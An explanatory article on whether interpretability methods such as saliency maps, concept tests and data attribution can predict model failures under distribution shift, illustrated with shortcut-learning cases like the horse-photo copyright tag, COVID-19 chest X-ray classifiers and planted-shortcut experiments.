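# Can explanation methods predict an agent's failures under distribution shift?

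## What it means to predict a failure from an explanation

A machine-learning system learns its behaviour from examples or trial and error, and its builders usually cannot tell what rule it has learned by inspecting it. An explanation method gives reasons for a trained model's outputs, using techniques that range from heat maps over the input to analyses of the model's internal parts. Engineers use these explanations for debugging, and courts or regulators may want them for accountability. People also hope they will show where a system will fail. Models often do well in conditions like those they were trained in and fail when conditions change, so someone who understood how a model works should be able to say beforehand which changes would make it fail. Whether existing methods provide that understanding has to be tested, and the test needs a careful definition of what counts as a prediction.

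### A robot that follows a line

Suppose a company trains a wheeled robot to deliver parcels on a campus. The robot is an agent, which means it takes in observations (camera images) and chooses actions (steer, speed up, stop). Its policy is the rule, stored in a neural network, that turns each observation into an action. The company trains the robot with reinforcement learning. The robot tries actions, a program awards a point (the reward) for each parcel that reaches the right door, and an algorithm adjusts the network so that actions that earn points become more common. On this campus, a yellow line runs from the depot to every door. After some weeks, the robot delivers every parcel, including those on test routes not used in training.

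Over the summer, a contractor repaints the lines, and one of them now ends at a loading bay. The robot follows that line to the bay, avoiding pedestrians as smoothly as before, and leaves the parcel there.

The repainting is a distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which a model is trained and those in which it is used. The test routes were in-distribution, meaning they resembled the training data, while the repainted campus is out-of-distribution, meaning it differs from that data systematically. The line is a shortcut, a cue the model relies on that goes with the right answer in training but not in general. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) groups many seemingly unrelated failures under this term, including those of image classifiers that recognise cows on grassland but miss them on a beach.

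The robot also stayed competent while it went wrong. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) study this kind of failure in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, where an agent keeps its skills after a shift but pursues something other than what its designers trained it for. A robot that spun its wheels the first time it met snow would show a failure of capability instead. Their formal test compares two probabilities of the agent's path τ through the new environment. The first, p_agt(τ), averages over the goals an agent might be pursuing, and the second, p_dev(τ), averages over policies treated as devices with no goal. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the reward is low and p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ) on average. Forecasting such a failure requires working out where the agent will go, not just expecting it to perform worse.

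Real robots behave similarly. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned π0, a large pretrained policy, on demonstrations with a robot arm. One camera viewpoint always came with one instruction, and a second viewpoint with another. When they gave the second instruction from the first viewpoint, the arm carried out the first instruction. It succeeded 20% of the time on such mismatched pairs. Adding demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both viewpoints, raised the success rate to 75%.

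### Why the training data leave the rule open

The delivery robot might have learned any of several rules. Suppose that every door on the campus also has a wheelchair ramp beside it.

| Rule | Campus as in training | Line repainted to the loading bay | Ramp moved to a side wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the yellow line | delivers | goes to the bay | delivers |
| Head for the ramp | delivers | delivers | goes to the side wall |
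| Find the door on the parcel label | delivers | delivers | delivers |

Every rule scores perfectly in the first column, and also on the test routes, because the engineers drew those routes from the same campus. Geirhos and colleagues created the same problem with pictures of stars and moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. Shape, number of white pixels and location each separated the two classes perfectly. The network used location, and its accuracy fell to chance once the objects could appear anywhere.

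Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in a maze game by rewarding it for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agent chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. During training, seeking the colour and seeking the shape would have earned the same reward.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues make the general point in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). Training looks for a predictor f with a low average error on the training distribution. Often many predictors have about equally low errors, and the paper calls this set F\*. Training returns one member of F\*, and which one can depend on accidents such as the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the seed. On ordinary test images,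 the accuracies clustered around 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points. On brightened images, the standard deviation was only 0.3 points, so the models differed much more under some changes than under others.

Language models can differ even more. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the usual test. On pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", they scored from 0% to 66.2%.

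D'Amour and colleagues distinguish these accidental shortcuts from structural ones, in which the misleading cue improves the training score and any well-optimised model will use it. Their example is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. In such cases, an analyst can foresee the failure by inspecting the data, without examining the model.

Xing and colleagues even offer a measure of how strongly training data invite a shortcut. Let u be what matters for the task, v an irrelevant cue, and let the data come from two equally large collections that share no values of either. Within each collection u and v vary independently. The normalised mutual information between them, which runs from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (each gives away the other), is then

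Ī(u, v) = 4 / (C + 4),

where C adds up the entropies, or amounts of variety, of u and v inside each collection. If the delivery robot trains on two campuses, each with one shade of line and one type of entrance, C is 0 and Ī is 1: the shade gives away the entrance. With two equally likely shades and two equally likely entrances on each campus, each entropy is one bit, C is 4 and Ī falls to one half.

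Such a figure measures how strongly the data set favors a shortcut, but not whether a particular robot learned it. The results with random seeds make it likely that two robots from the same production run would sometimes learn different rules. An explanation method might identify the rule a particular robot learned, which neither the test score nor the data set does.

### The kinds of explanation

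A saliency map is a picture marking the parts of an input that most affect an output. It is one kind of feature attribution, which assigns each input feature a share of the credit for an output. For the robot, it might be a camera image with the yellow line highlighted. In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work in which saliency maps looked plausible even on networks with random, untrained weights. A highlighted line may therefore reflect the contrast in the image rather than anything the robot learned.

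Concept-based methods use concepts a person would recognise, such as "line" or "door". Some test whether the network's internal state represents a concept and how much the output depends on it. Others force the network to pass its decision through a list of such concepts.

Training-example ranking, also called data attribution, lists the training examples most responsible for a behaviour, such as forty runs along freshly painted lines. Biderman and colleagues warn that the answer depends on what the analyst holds fixed, because asking what would happen after retraining on reshuffled data differs from asking how each example affected this one finished model.

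A readable policy replaces the network with something a person can follow, usually a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no tests such as "If there is yellow left of centre, steer left." Researchers fit the tree to imitate the network and report its fidelity, the share of cases in which the two agree.

Finally, researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find what each component of a network computes. Their basic experiment is ablation, in which they disable part of the model and see what changes. If the robot loses its way when an engineer switches off the units that respond to yellow, those units mattered, at least on the routes where the engineer tried it.

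### Plausible, faithful, predictive

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two qualities of explanations that researchers had often conflated. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation looks to people, and faithfulness is how well it matches the causes of the model's output. A third standard is predictive power, which is whether the explanation lets someone work out what the model will do on new inputs. The usual measure of predictive power is simulatability, or how accurately a person or another program can guess the model's output on those inputs when given the explanation. High simulatability on ordinary inputs does not guarantee high simulatability after a distribution shift.

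Suppose the company adds a text generator to the robot, trained on explanations that human couriers wrote. Before each trip, the generator prints "heading for the door on the label". This sentence is plausible, but it is false for a robot that follows lines, and a reader who believed it would expect the repainting to cause no trouble. Jacovi and Goldberg use this kind of generator as an example of a method whose explanations are plausible but not guaranteed to be faithful.

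Suppose an engineer produces a decision tree that agrees with the network on every test route, which makes it faithful by the usual measure. The network may still contain a backup, such as steering by the kerb, that matters only when the line is missing. The tree would leave this out because no test route called for it. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues found gaps like this in small language models they had trained to match brackets (*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, 2023). They simplified a model's attention mechanism (the part that selects which earlier symbols to use) down to four dimensions. The simplified copy made nearly the same predictions as the original on ordinary test data. On unseen bracket patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the copy made more mistakes. A different simplification slightly outperformed the original on brackets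 nested more deeply than in training. An analyst relying on the first copy would have predicted a failure that didn't happen, and one relying on the second would have been somewhat too optimistic about the original.

An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heat map over text that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust the model's answer when punctuation is highlighted, and would make better decisions, even though the map has no connection with how the model reached its answer. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) defend the less contrived possibility that an internal pattern predicts behaviour without causing it (*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*).

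Predictions about behaviour are easier to test than claims about a model's reasoning, because researchers can run the model and check the result. Nobody can observe the reasoning directly, so researchers assess faithfulness through indirect tests. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these tests rest on different assumptions and treats validation as an open problem. Few methods have done well on prediction so far. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) grades four common families of methods on predictability and gives two a "maybe" and two a fail.

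### Four questions for each case

The cases in the following sections come from different fields and use different methods. The same questions apply to all of them.

1. Did someone produce the explanation before the shift?
2. Did it name a specific change?
3. Did anyone check the prediction by running the model under that change?
4. Did it beat a behavioural baseline?

The prediction has to come before the failure because an explanation is easy to find afterwards. Once the parcel has turned up at the loading bay, an engineer can make a saliency map, see that it highlights the line, and conclude that the line explains where the robot went. If the robot had gone to the side wall, a map that highlighted the ramp would have seemed just as convincing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares interpretability research with psychology before its replication crisis. One remedy psychologists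 adopted, which the paper cites, was pre-registration, where researchers write down their hypothesis before they see the result. An advance prediction meets that standard because it states which change will break a model before anyone runs the model under that change.

Detecting a shift already under way is a different task. Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation Shift*, compute feature attributions for old and new data, then train a classifier to tell the two sets apart. If the classifier does no better than chance, they conclude that the model is treating both sets of data the same way. For the delivery robot, this method might raise a useful alarm on the first morning after the repainting, but it cannot warn the company in June because it needs the new camera images.

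The requirement to name a specific change rules out forecasts that cannot be wrong. "The robot may struggle in unfamiliar surroundings" is true of every robot, whereas "If a line ends somewhere other than a door, the robot will go to the end of the line" could turn out to be false. Biderman and colleagues want interpretability claims to include predictions of the second kind, about when a model will generalise and when it will fail. Their example of good practice is Darwin, who in 1862 saw an orchid with a nectar tube almost 30 centimetres long and predicted a moth with a tongue about as long. Naturalists found the moth more than four decades later.

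The hardest test for an explanation is to beat a behavioural baseline, which is a set of predictions made only from a model's inputs and outputs. Someone who watched the robot for a day might notice it hugging the line round a needless bend and guess how it would fail. The gain in predictive accuracy that an explanation gives over such a baseline is its uplift. Explanations also have to compete with plain testing. D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests, which are trials on inputs designed to probe one particular expectation. An afternoon of trials with yellow tape would expose the robot's habit, so the most an explanation could contribute there is the idea for the test.

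A method can also predict failures without explaining them. In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested this on a robot arm that grasped objects about 65% of the time. They used an image generator to edit ordinary camera pictures, for example by adding a person or changing the lighting, and measured how far the policy's internal representation of each edited picture was from its representations of the training pictures. They used the share of edited pictures beyond a threshold distance as the predicted failure rate. Across twelve changes and more than 500 real trials, the predicted success rates for two policies differed from the actual rates by 0.10 and 0.19 on average. The method correctly predicted that a change in table height, which cut one policy's success rate to about 10%, would be far more harmful than a person standing close by, which had little effect.

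This method uses the policy's internal representations, so it is not a purely behavioural baseline, but it is a demanding standard for any explanation that claims to predict failures. It scores only changes that somebody has thought to list and that are visible in a picture, so it would miss an object that looks the same but weighs more. An explanation could still do better in these areas. For example, a correct account of the delivery robot's rule would give people a reason to add "repainted lines" to the list.

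## Horse photographs and chest X-rays: shortcuts found in working image classifiers

The shortcuts in this section arose by accident, in classifiers that scored well on their usual tests. Heat maps exposed the shortcut in a classifier of horse photographs before anyone had seen the classifier fail. For classifiers that detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays, researchers measured the failure first, then used explanations to find its cause.

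### A tag in the corner of the picture

For years, researchers compared image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015), in *Analyzing Classifiers*, used it to study a deep neural network and a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that scores a picture by weighting statistics computed over small patches of it. On horses, the network's average precision, a measure of how well a classifier ranks horse pictures above the rest, was 81.6%, almost the same as the Fisher vector classifier's 80.5%.

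The team then made a heat map for each decision with a method called layer-wise relevance propagation. It takes the classifier's score for "horse" and shares it out backwards, layer by layer, until every pixel has a share. A unit j with relevance R_j passes it back to the units that fed it, in proportion to their contributions z_ij:

R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) R_j

If a unit with relevance 6 received contributions of 2 and 1 from its inputs, those inputs get relevance 4 and 2. In the basic version, the pixels' shares add up to the original score. For the Fisher vector classifier, Bach and colleagues used a variant that is more numerically stable but doesn't preserve the total exactly. To check that the maps had some connection with the classifier's behaviour, they replaced parts of a picture with random features. The score fell faster when they started with the parts the map rated most relevant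 than when they went in random order.

On horse pictures, the network's maps highlighted the horse, while the Fisher vector classifier's maps highlighted the bottom left corner, where some pictures carried a small copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse pictures in the collection had the tag because they came from the same online source. The tag helped the classifier in both training and testing, since both sets of pictures came from the same collection. Bach and colleagues predicted that removing the tag would considerably reduce the classifier's performance but not affect the network's. They also noticed that the Fisher vector classifier recognised boats by the water below them, and predicted that it would do badly on boats out of the water.

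An overlapping team, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), ran these tests in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. When they edited the tag out of a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, it classified the car as a horse. Removing the tag from horse pictures left the network's output virtually unchanged. The Fisher vector classifier labelled a shipwreck on dry land an aeroplane, while the network still used the outline of the wreck as evidence for a boat.

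The title refers to a horse called Hans, who seemed to understand human language. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), Hans relied on the facial expressions of the people asking the questions and could not answer when he couldn't see their faces.

The explanation came before the failure and identified a specific change, which the researchers then tested on the classifier. However, they produced the failure with an image editor, and its likely size is easy to overstate. Only a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag, and the classifier already had to recognize the other horses without one. Removing every tag could make it miss at most the horses in the tagged pictures.

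Lapuschkin and colleagues also compared the maps with a behavioural baseline, which identified the classes where the two classifiers' scores differed most. These were birds, dogs and sheep. The scores for horses were almost equal, so the baseline did not reveal the tag. Once the maps had revealed it, the researchers could confirm its effect from outputs alone. The Fisher vector classifier found a considerably larger share of the horses in tagged pictures than in untagged ones, while the tag made little difference to the network.

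Comparing scores class by class is a weak baseline, however. Lapuschkin and colleagues argue that watching outputs would not have been enough, since the tag had gone unnoticed for almost a decade. That delay is better evidence that people did not look for the tag than that they could not have found it. The maps gave researchers a reason to look in that corner, but anyone who looked through the horse pictures for shortcuts might also have spotted the tag, and cutting it out would then have been an ordinary stress test.

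### Sorting thousands of maps

Reading heat maps one at a time is slow, and a shortcut that affects few pictures is easy to miss. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis, which groups similar maps automatically. It shrinks every map for a class to a small grid, such as 20 by 20 cells, and links each map to the maps most like it. If W is the matrix of links and D is the diagonal matrix of each map's link count, then L = D − W has one zero eigenvalue for every group of maps with no links to maps outside it. In practice, groups usually overlap a little, so the analyst looks for a few eigenvalues close to zero followed by a jump. A person then judges whether each group reflects a sensible way to recognise the object.

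The Fisher vector classifier's horse maps fell into four groups in this analysis. One centred on a horse and rider, one on hurdles and other riding equipment, and two on the tag, one for upright pictures and one for wide ones.

The method also found a group of aeroplane maps that highlighted padding in the deep network's input pictures, although the 2015 study had credited this network with relying on the objects themselves. The network accepts only square pictures, so the researchers had filled the space above and below wide ones by copying the pixels at the edge. For aeroplanes this usually produced plain blue bands. The researchers had missed the highlighted bands when they inspected the maps for all 20 classes by hand.

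Lapuschkin and colleagues then tested the idea by filling the space in other ways. Every alternative lowered the network's average "aeroplane" score on aeroplane pictures. Random noise lowered it most, and sky blue lowered it less than randomly chosen colours did. On pictures without aeroplanes, plain filling raised the aeroplane score compared with noise or mirrored image content, and the effect was larger above and below the picture than at the sides. They predicted that a camera pointed at the sky might cause many false alarms, but did not report testing one.

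The padding example shows why it is risky to conclude from maps that a model has no shortcuts. The same network had passed a visual inspection four years earlier, partly because most of its maps did highlight aeroplanes. It is hard to judge how often maps miss a shortcut from accidental finds like these, so other researchers plant shortcuts on purpose.

### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a system to find out what it had learned. Their first data set, modeled on those in the published work, combined 408 COVID-19-positive X-rays from scientific publications and websites with 112,120 negative ones from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the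 two sources, medical or not, therefore separated the positive X-rays from the negative ones.

The second data set had 1,596 positive and 96,270 negative X-rays, all from the same region of Spain, which made it look safer than the first. However, the negative X-rays came from one hospital and the positive ones from several, and the two groups were collected over different periods.

A network trained on the first data set did very well on new X-rays from the same sources but lost half of its predictive performance on the Spanish ones. Networks trained on the Spanish data also did well on Spanish X-rays and badly on the other set. The researchers considered explanations other than shortcuts. Simpler models showed the same drop in performance. The original network's performance also dropped when the researchers counted Spanish patients as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19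 in their X-rays, which ruled out the possibility that the Spanish cases were too mild to see.

Only then did they turn to explanations, an order that Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* confirms. Their saliency maps used a method called expected gradients. It blends the X-ray gradually with reference images, in this case COVID-19-negative ones, and tracks how sensitive the output is to each pixel along the way. With x the X-ray, x′ a reference image, f the network's output and α a random number between 0 and 1, the importance of pixel i is

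φ_i = E[(x_i − x′_i) · ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i],

where E is the average over reference images and values of α. A pixel scores highly if it differs from the references and the output responds to that difference.

The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, where the disease appears. They also highlighted the letters that mark a patient's left or right side, arrows drawn on published images, the edges of the picture, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart.

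The researchers then used generated images to look for differences the maps might have missed. They trained one network to turn negative X-rays into convincing positive ones and another to do the reverse, and required that a picture converted one way and then back be nearly unchanged. The networks made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect, but they also added or removed side markers and changed the brightness of the borders. The original classifiers reliably switched their diagnosis when given the altered pictures.

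To test the markers, DeGrave and colleagues swapped them between a positive and a negative X-ray. The classifier's log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative patient, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 for the positive one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive patient's log odds as much as the marker did, and only four raised the negative patient's log odds more. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the picture, where they tended to appear in the positive images, raised the log odds by 6.57. These figures come from individual X-rays, so they show that the cues could change the classifier's output but not how often they decided a diagnosis.

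### What a hospital could have predicted

Suppose a hospital had received this classifier with saliency maps but no test results from elsewhere. Its radiologists would have seen that the maps highlighted letters, which they know are not a sign of disease. With some of the training images, they could have compared the markers with their own. They could then have predicted false alarms if their markers resembled those in the positive images, or missed cases if they resembled those in the negative images. They could have tested either prediction on a few patients' X-rays with only an image editor.

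The maps were not enough to work out how much accuracy the hospital would lose. They highlighted lungs as well as letters, and a highlighted lung may reflect disease or just the image's exposure. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes the same limit in current interpretability tools, which can identify shortcuts but not measure their effect on performance.

The hospital could also have predicted trouble without any maps, by reading how the developers had assembled the data. According to an Allen School (2021) news article, DeGrave and colleagues suspected from the start that the models might learn to recognise the data sets instead of the disease. Software can help with this check. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used classifiers that each test whether one possible cue, such as sharpness or contrast, separates positive from negative images.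 Both cues did so in COVIDx, a public collection, but not in three collections that medical professionals had curated. The maps added evidence of which shortcuts this particular classifier had taken.

Testing the classifier on X-rays from another hospital would have revealed the loss of accuracy most directly. But an outside test exposes a shortcut only if the cue no longer correlates with the disease at the new site. If most of the positive patients at both hospitals were men, a classifier that recognised men would score better than chance at both, and the outside result would seem to confirm that it had learned to detect the disease.

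DeGrave and colleagues found that this danger was realistic. Networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction from which the X-ray was taken, even in images from new hospitals. Differences in how patients were positioned also carried over from one data set to the other. Half of the performance disappeared on outside data, and some of the rest might have depended on such shared cues, so they concluded that only a minority of the original performance came from real signs of COVID-19. The inference is reasonable, but they did not measure how much of the remaining half depended on those cues.

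### Newer models, similar shortcuts

Developers now build many vision systems by adapting a large model pretrained on general data to particular tasks. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024), Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues looked for shortcuts in such models by mapping which parts of two pictures made a model treat them as similar. On pictures of garbage trucks, the maps for a model called CLIP highlighted a printed logo, while those for two other models highlighted the truck. The researchers then added a logo to every picture in a test with eight kinds of truck.

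| Model | Highlighted in the maps | Accuracy on original pictures | Accuracy with logo added |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | logo | 85.0% | 80.5% |
| SimCLR | truck | 74.8% | 74.5% |
| Barlow Twins | truck | 80.2% | 80.2% |

The maps correctly indicated which model would do worse, which is harder than finding one model's weakness. But a tester could have thought to test for the logo without the maps, because earlier work had reported the same shortcut in other classifiers.

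The change in their factory example is more like one that might happen by accident. A simple detector of manufacturing defects relied partly on very fine detail in the background, according to its maps. Kauffmann and colleagues replaced the software that shrinks the photographs with a better version that smooths out such detail. The share of defects the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%, even though the picture quality had improved. Blurring the detector's input almost eliminated this increase.

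Cooke and colleagues tested chest X-ray classifiers by editing the X-rays instead of using saliency maps. They used an image generator to add one disease at a time to scans of healthy patients, then ran four pretrained models on the edited scans. In every model, adding one disease changed the predictions for all the others tested. For example, adding a lung mass raised the scores of one model, Ark+, for every other finding by 20 to 58 percentile points. The generator may have caused some of this, because it often enlarged the heart as a side effect. Even so, the experiment found a shortcut that saliency maps would have trouble showing, because the misleading cue was a real disease in a place where a radiologist would look.

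Chest drains are a more familiar problem. Doctors insert them to treat a collapsed lung, so a model that relies on the drain recognises patients who have already been diagnosed. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) cite an older network that scored 0.94 at ranking sick patients above healthy ones on images with drains and 0.77 on images without, where 0.5 is guessing. They trained small classifiers on the internal layers of a newer model, MedCLIP, and found signs of the same shortcut in its later layers. The gap in the final scores was much smaller, at 0.84 against 0.81. The evidence is also shaky, because three of the five images they checked by eye had a drain that the labels had missed.

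*Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) still calls shortcut learning an open problem in medical imaging. It proposes recalibrating a model's scores separately for groups such as patients with and without a drain, so someone must first identify the drain as a shortcut.

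## Image classifiers with shortcuts planted on purpose

Researchers can measure how often explanations miss a shortcut by planting one in the training data and checking whether an explanation reveals it. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested feature attribution, a concept-based method and training-example ranking this way. The paper focuses mainly on users who don't know what to look for, such as an engineer who receives a network that detects knee arthritis in X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the image.

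### Planting a shortcut and checking that it took

The team used three tasks: sorting hand X-rays into five stages of bone development, grading arthritis from knee X-rays, and recognising ten dog breeds. In each task they added a signal to the training pictures of one class. For example, they pasted the tag "MGH" onto the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty. The other two signals were a pattern of vertical stripes and a blurred background. People notice the tag and the stripes easily, but the team classed the blur as non-visible.

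A network trained on such pictures will not necessarily use the signal, so the researchers defined a spurious score to check. They took pictures without the signal that the model had put in some other class, added the signal, and counted how many moved to the contaminated class j:

score = P(model predicts j with the signal added | it predicted another class without it).

Suppose a model puts 200 untagged hand X-rays in age groups other than "pre-puberty". If adding the tag changes its prediction to "pre-puberty" for 180 of them, its score is 0.90. If the prediction changes for only 12, the score is 0.06. Adebayo and colleagues called a model "spurious" if it scored above 0.85 for one of the signals, and "normal" if it scored below 0.1 for all three signals and every class. A model whose highest score was 0.50 would count as neither.

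The experiments therefore compare models that depend almost entirely on a signal with models that ignore it. Models often depend less heavily on accidental shortcuts, such as the horse tag.

The spurious score is itself a stress test, and it can be computed without an explanation method. Explanations are potentially much more useful when the shortcut is unknown, because then nobody knows which signal to add to the images.

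### Three measures of a useful explanation

Adebayo and colleagues scored heat maps with the structural similarity index, a standard measure of how alike two images look. Identical images score 1 and unrelated ones close to 0. The team counted scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high.

The researchers test detection of a known signal by giving a spurious model a picture that contains the signal. They then compare the model's heat map with an ideal map that marks only the signal. A high score means the two maps match closely.

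The cause-for-concern measure represents the situation of an engineer who has only clean pictures. The researchers give the same clean picture to a spurious model and a normal one and compare the two maps. A high score is bad because it means the spurious model's map looks like the normal model's.

The test for false alarms compares the two models' maps for a picture that contains the signal. If the maps are very similar, the normal model appears to rely on the signal as much as the spurious one does. A variant compares the normal model's map with the ideal map for the spurious model, and a high similarity score again indicates a false alarm.

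The team tested four kinds of heat map. A gradient map shows how strongly the class score responds to a tiny change in each pixel. SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of 50 noisy copies of the picture. Integrated Gradients is much like the method DeGrave and colleagues used on chest X-rays, but uses a blank picture as the reference. Guided Backprop traces the score back through the network, discarding negative contributions on the way. The scores for the hand X-rays were as follows.

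| Signal and measure | Better if | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, known-signal detection | high | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag, cause for concern | low | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag, false alarm | low | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Tag, false alarm against ideal map | low | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Blur, known-signal detection | high | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
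| Blur, cause for concern | low | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Blur, false alarm | low | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

All four methods marked the tag when it was in the picture, and the results for stripes were similar. None reliably marked the blurred background, even though the models depended on it just as heavily. Guided Backprop was best at marking a known tag and worst on the other tag measures, because its maps looked much the same for every model.

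False alarms were a serious problem. On the dog pictures, gradient maps scored 0.71 for similarity to the ideal map in spurious models and 0.76 in normal models, which ignored the tag. A bright tag on such a map is therefore almost no evidence that the model uses the tag.

The researchers concluded that the maps do not reveal an unknown tag, but the cause-for-concern scores are not strong evidence for this. For every method except Guided Backprop, the scores in the three tasks ranged from 0.32 to 0.42, which is only weak similarity on the team's own scale. So the maps of spurious and normal models did differ on clean pictures. The conclusion may well be right, because that difference is of little use to an engineer who has only one model, and two normal models that started from different random seeds might differ just as much.

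### Concepts and training examples

The concept-based method was TCAV, short for testing with concept activation vectors. The user collects pictures that show a concept, such as a wrist, and trains a simple classifier to distinguish them from other pictures using the network's internal state. The classifier gives a direction in that internal state that represents "wrist", and TCAV measures how sensitive a class score is to changes in that direction. For the hand X-rays, a radiologist marked six anatomical concepts, including finger joints and forearm bones, and the researchers added the planted signals as concepts too.

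When the tag or the stripes were among the concepts tested, TCAV showed that the spurious models relied on them. It was poor at detecting the blur, even when the researchers tested for it directly. When they compared only the anatomical concepts, a statistical test found no difference between spurious and normal models, so a user who had not thought of the tag would have seen nothing wrong. TCAV was less prone to false alarms than the heat maps.

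Adebayo and colleagues also tried a method that proposes concepts automatically by cutting pictures into segments and treating them as candidates. It isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

The training-example rankings came from influence functions, which estimate how much the error on one test picture would change if a given training picture counted for more. When the test picture contained a signal, a spurious model's top-ranked training pictures included more with that signal. This was true for all three signals, including the blur. But the user has to pick a test picture with the signal and then notice what the top-ranked pictures have in common. A popular check on such lists is the share of top-ranked pictures that belong to the same class as the test picture. This share rose in the spurious models, so an engineer who relied on it might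 have trusted them more.

### What 200 people did with the explanations

The researchers then asked 200 people to judge dog-breed classifiers. About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before, and 52 had no familiarity with the field. Each person rated how likely they were to recommend a model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason. A random half of the design warned participants about possible spurious signals and the other half did not. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, influential training pictures or, in the control condition, only the model's predictions. The medians were:

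| Shown | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, every kind of explanation lowered the median rating of the spurious model from 4 to 3. The drop was statistically significant, but 3 is the middle of the scale, so the participants did not reject the model. The influential pictures also lowered the normal model's rating to 3, so they may have just made people more cautious in general. Only the participants who had both a warning and TCAV scores rejected the spurious model. Those who saw SmoothGrad did not reject it even when they knew about the possible signals.

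The control condition was a weak behavioural baseline because participants saw predictions but could not choose new pictures or edit old ones. A warned participant with an image editor could have pasted the signal onto a different breed and seen the prediction change. The study compared explanations only with looking at outputs, so it doesn't show how they compare with testing.

### Can a trained classifier read what people cannot?

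Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, accepted that people struggle to find unknown shortcuts but asked whether the explanations contain the information needed to find them. They replaced the human reader with a second classifier, which predicts from an explanation whether it came from a spurious or a normal model.

For each planted signal, the researchers trained 100 spurious and 100 normal models. They trained the reader on explanations from 70 models of each kind, then tested it on explanations from the other 30 of each, using pictures it had not seen. The explainer divergence score is the reader's accuracy on that test, where guessing would score 0.5.

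The measure has a basis in information theory. If the reader is as good as possible, its average error (the cross-entropy loss, in bits) is

loss ≈ 1 − D,

where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of explanations. D is 0 if spurious and normal models produce the same explanations equally often, and 1 if their explanations never overlap. In practice the readers were rarely good enough for this formula to hold, so the team reported accuracy instead.

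Accuracy means the same thing for a heat map as for a list of training pictures, whereas the measures of Adebayo and colleagues define similarity differently for each. Cardozo and colleagues also found that the older measures could fail to identify a useless explanation. On a toy task with hearts and ovals, they compared ideal heat maps with maps of random noise. The known-signal measure gave the ideal maps 1.00 and the noise 0.97, while the reader's accuracy was 0.82 on the ideal maps and 0.51 on the noise.

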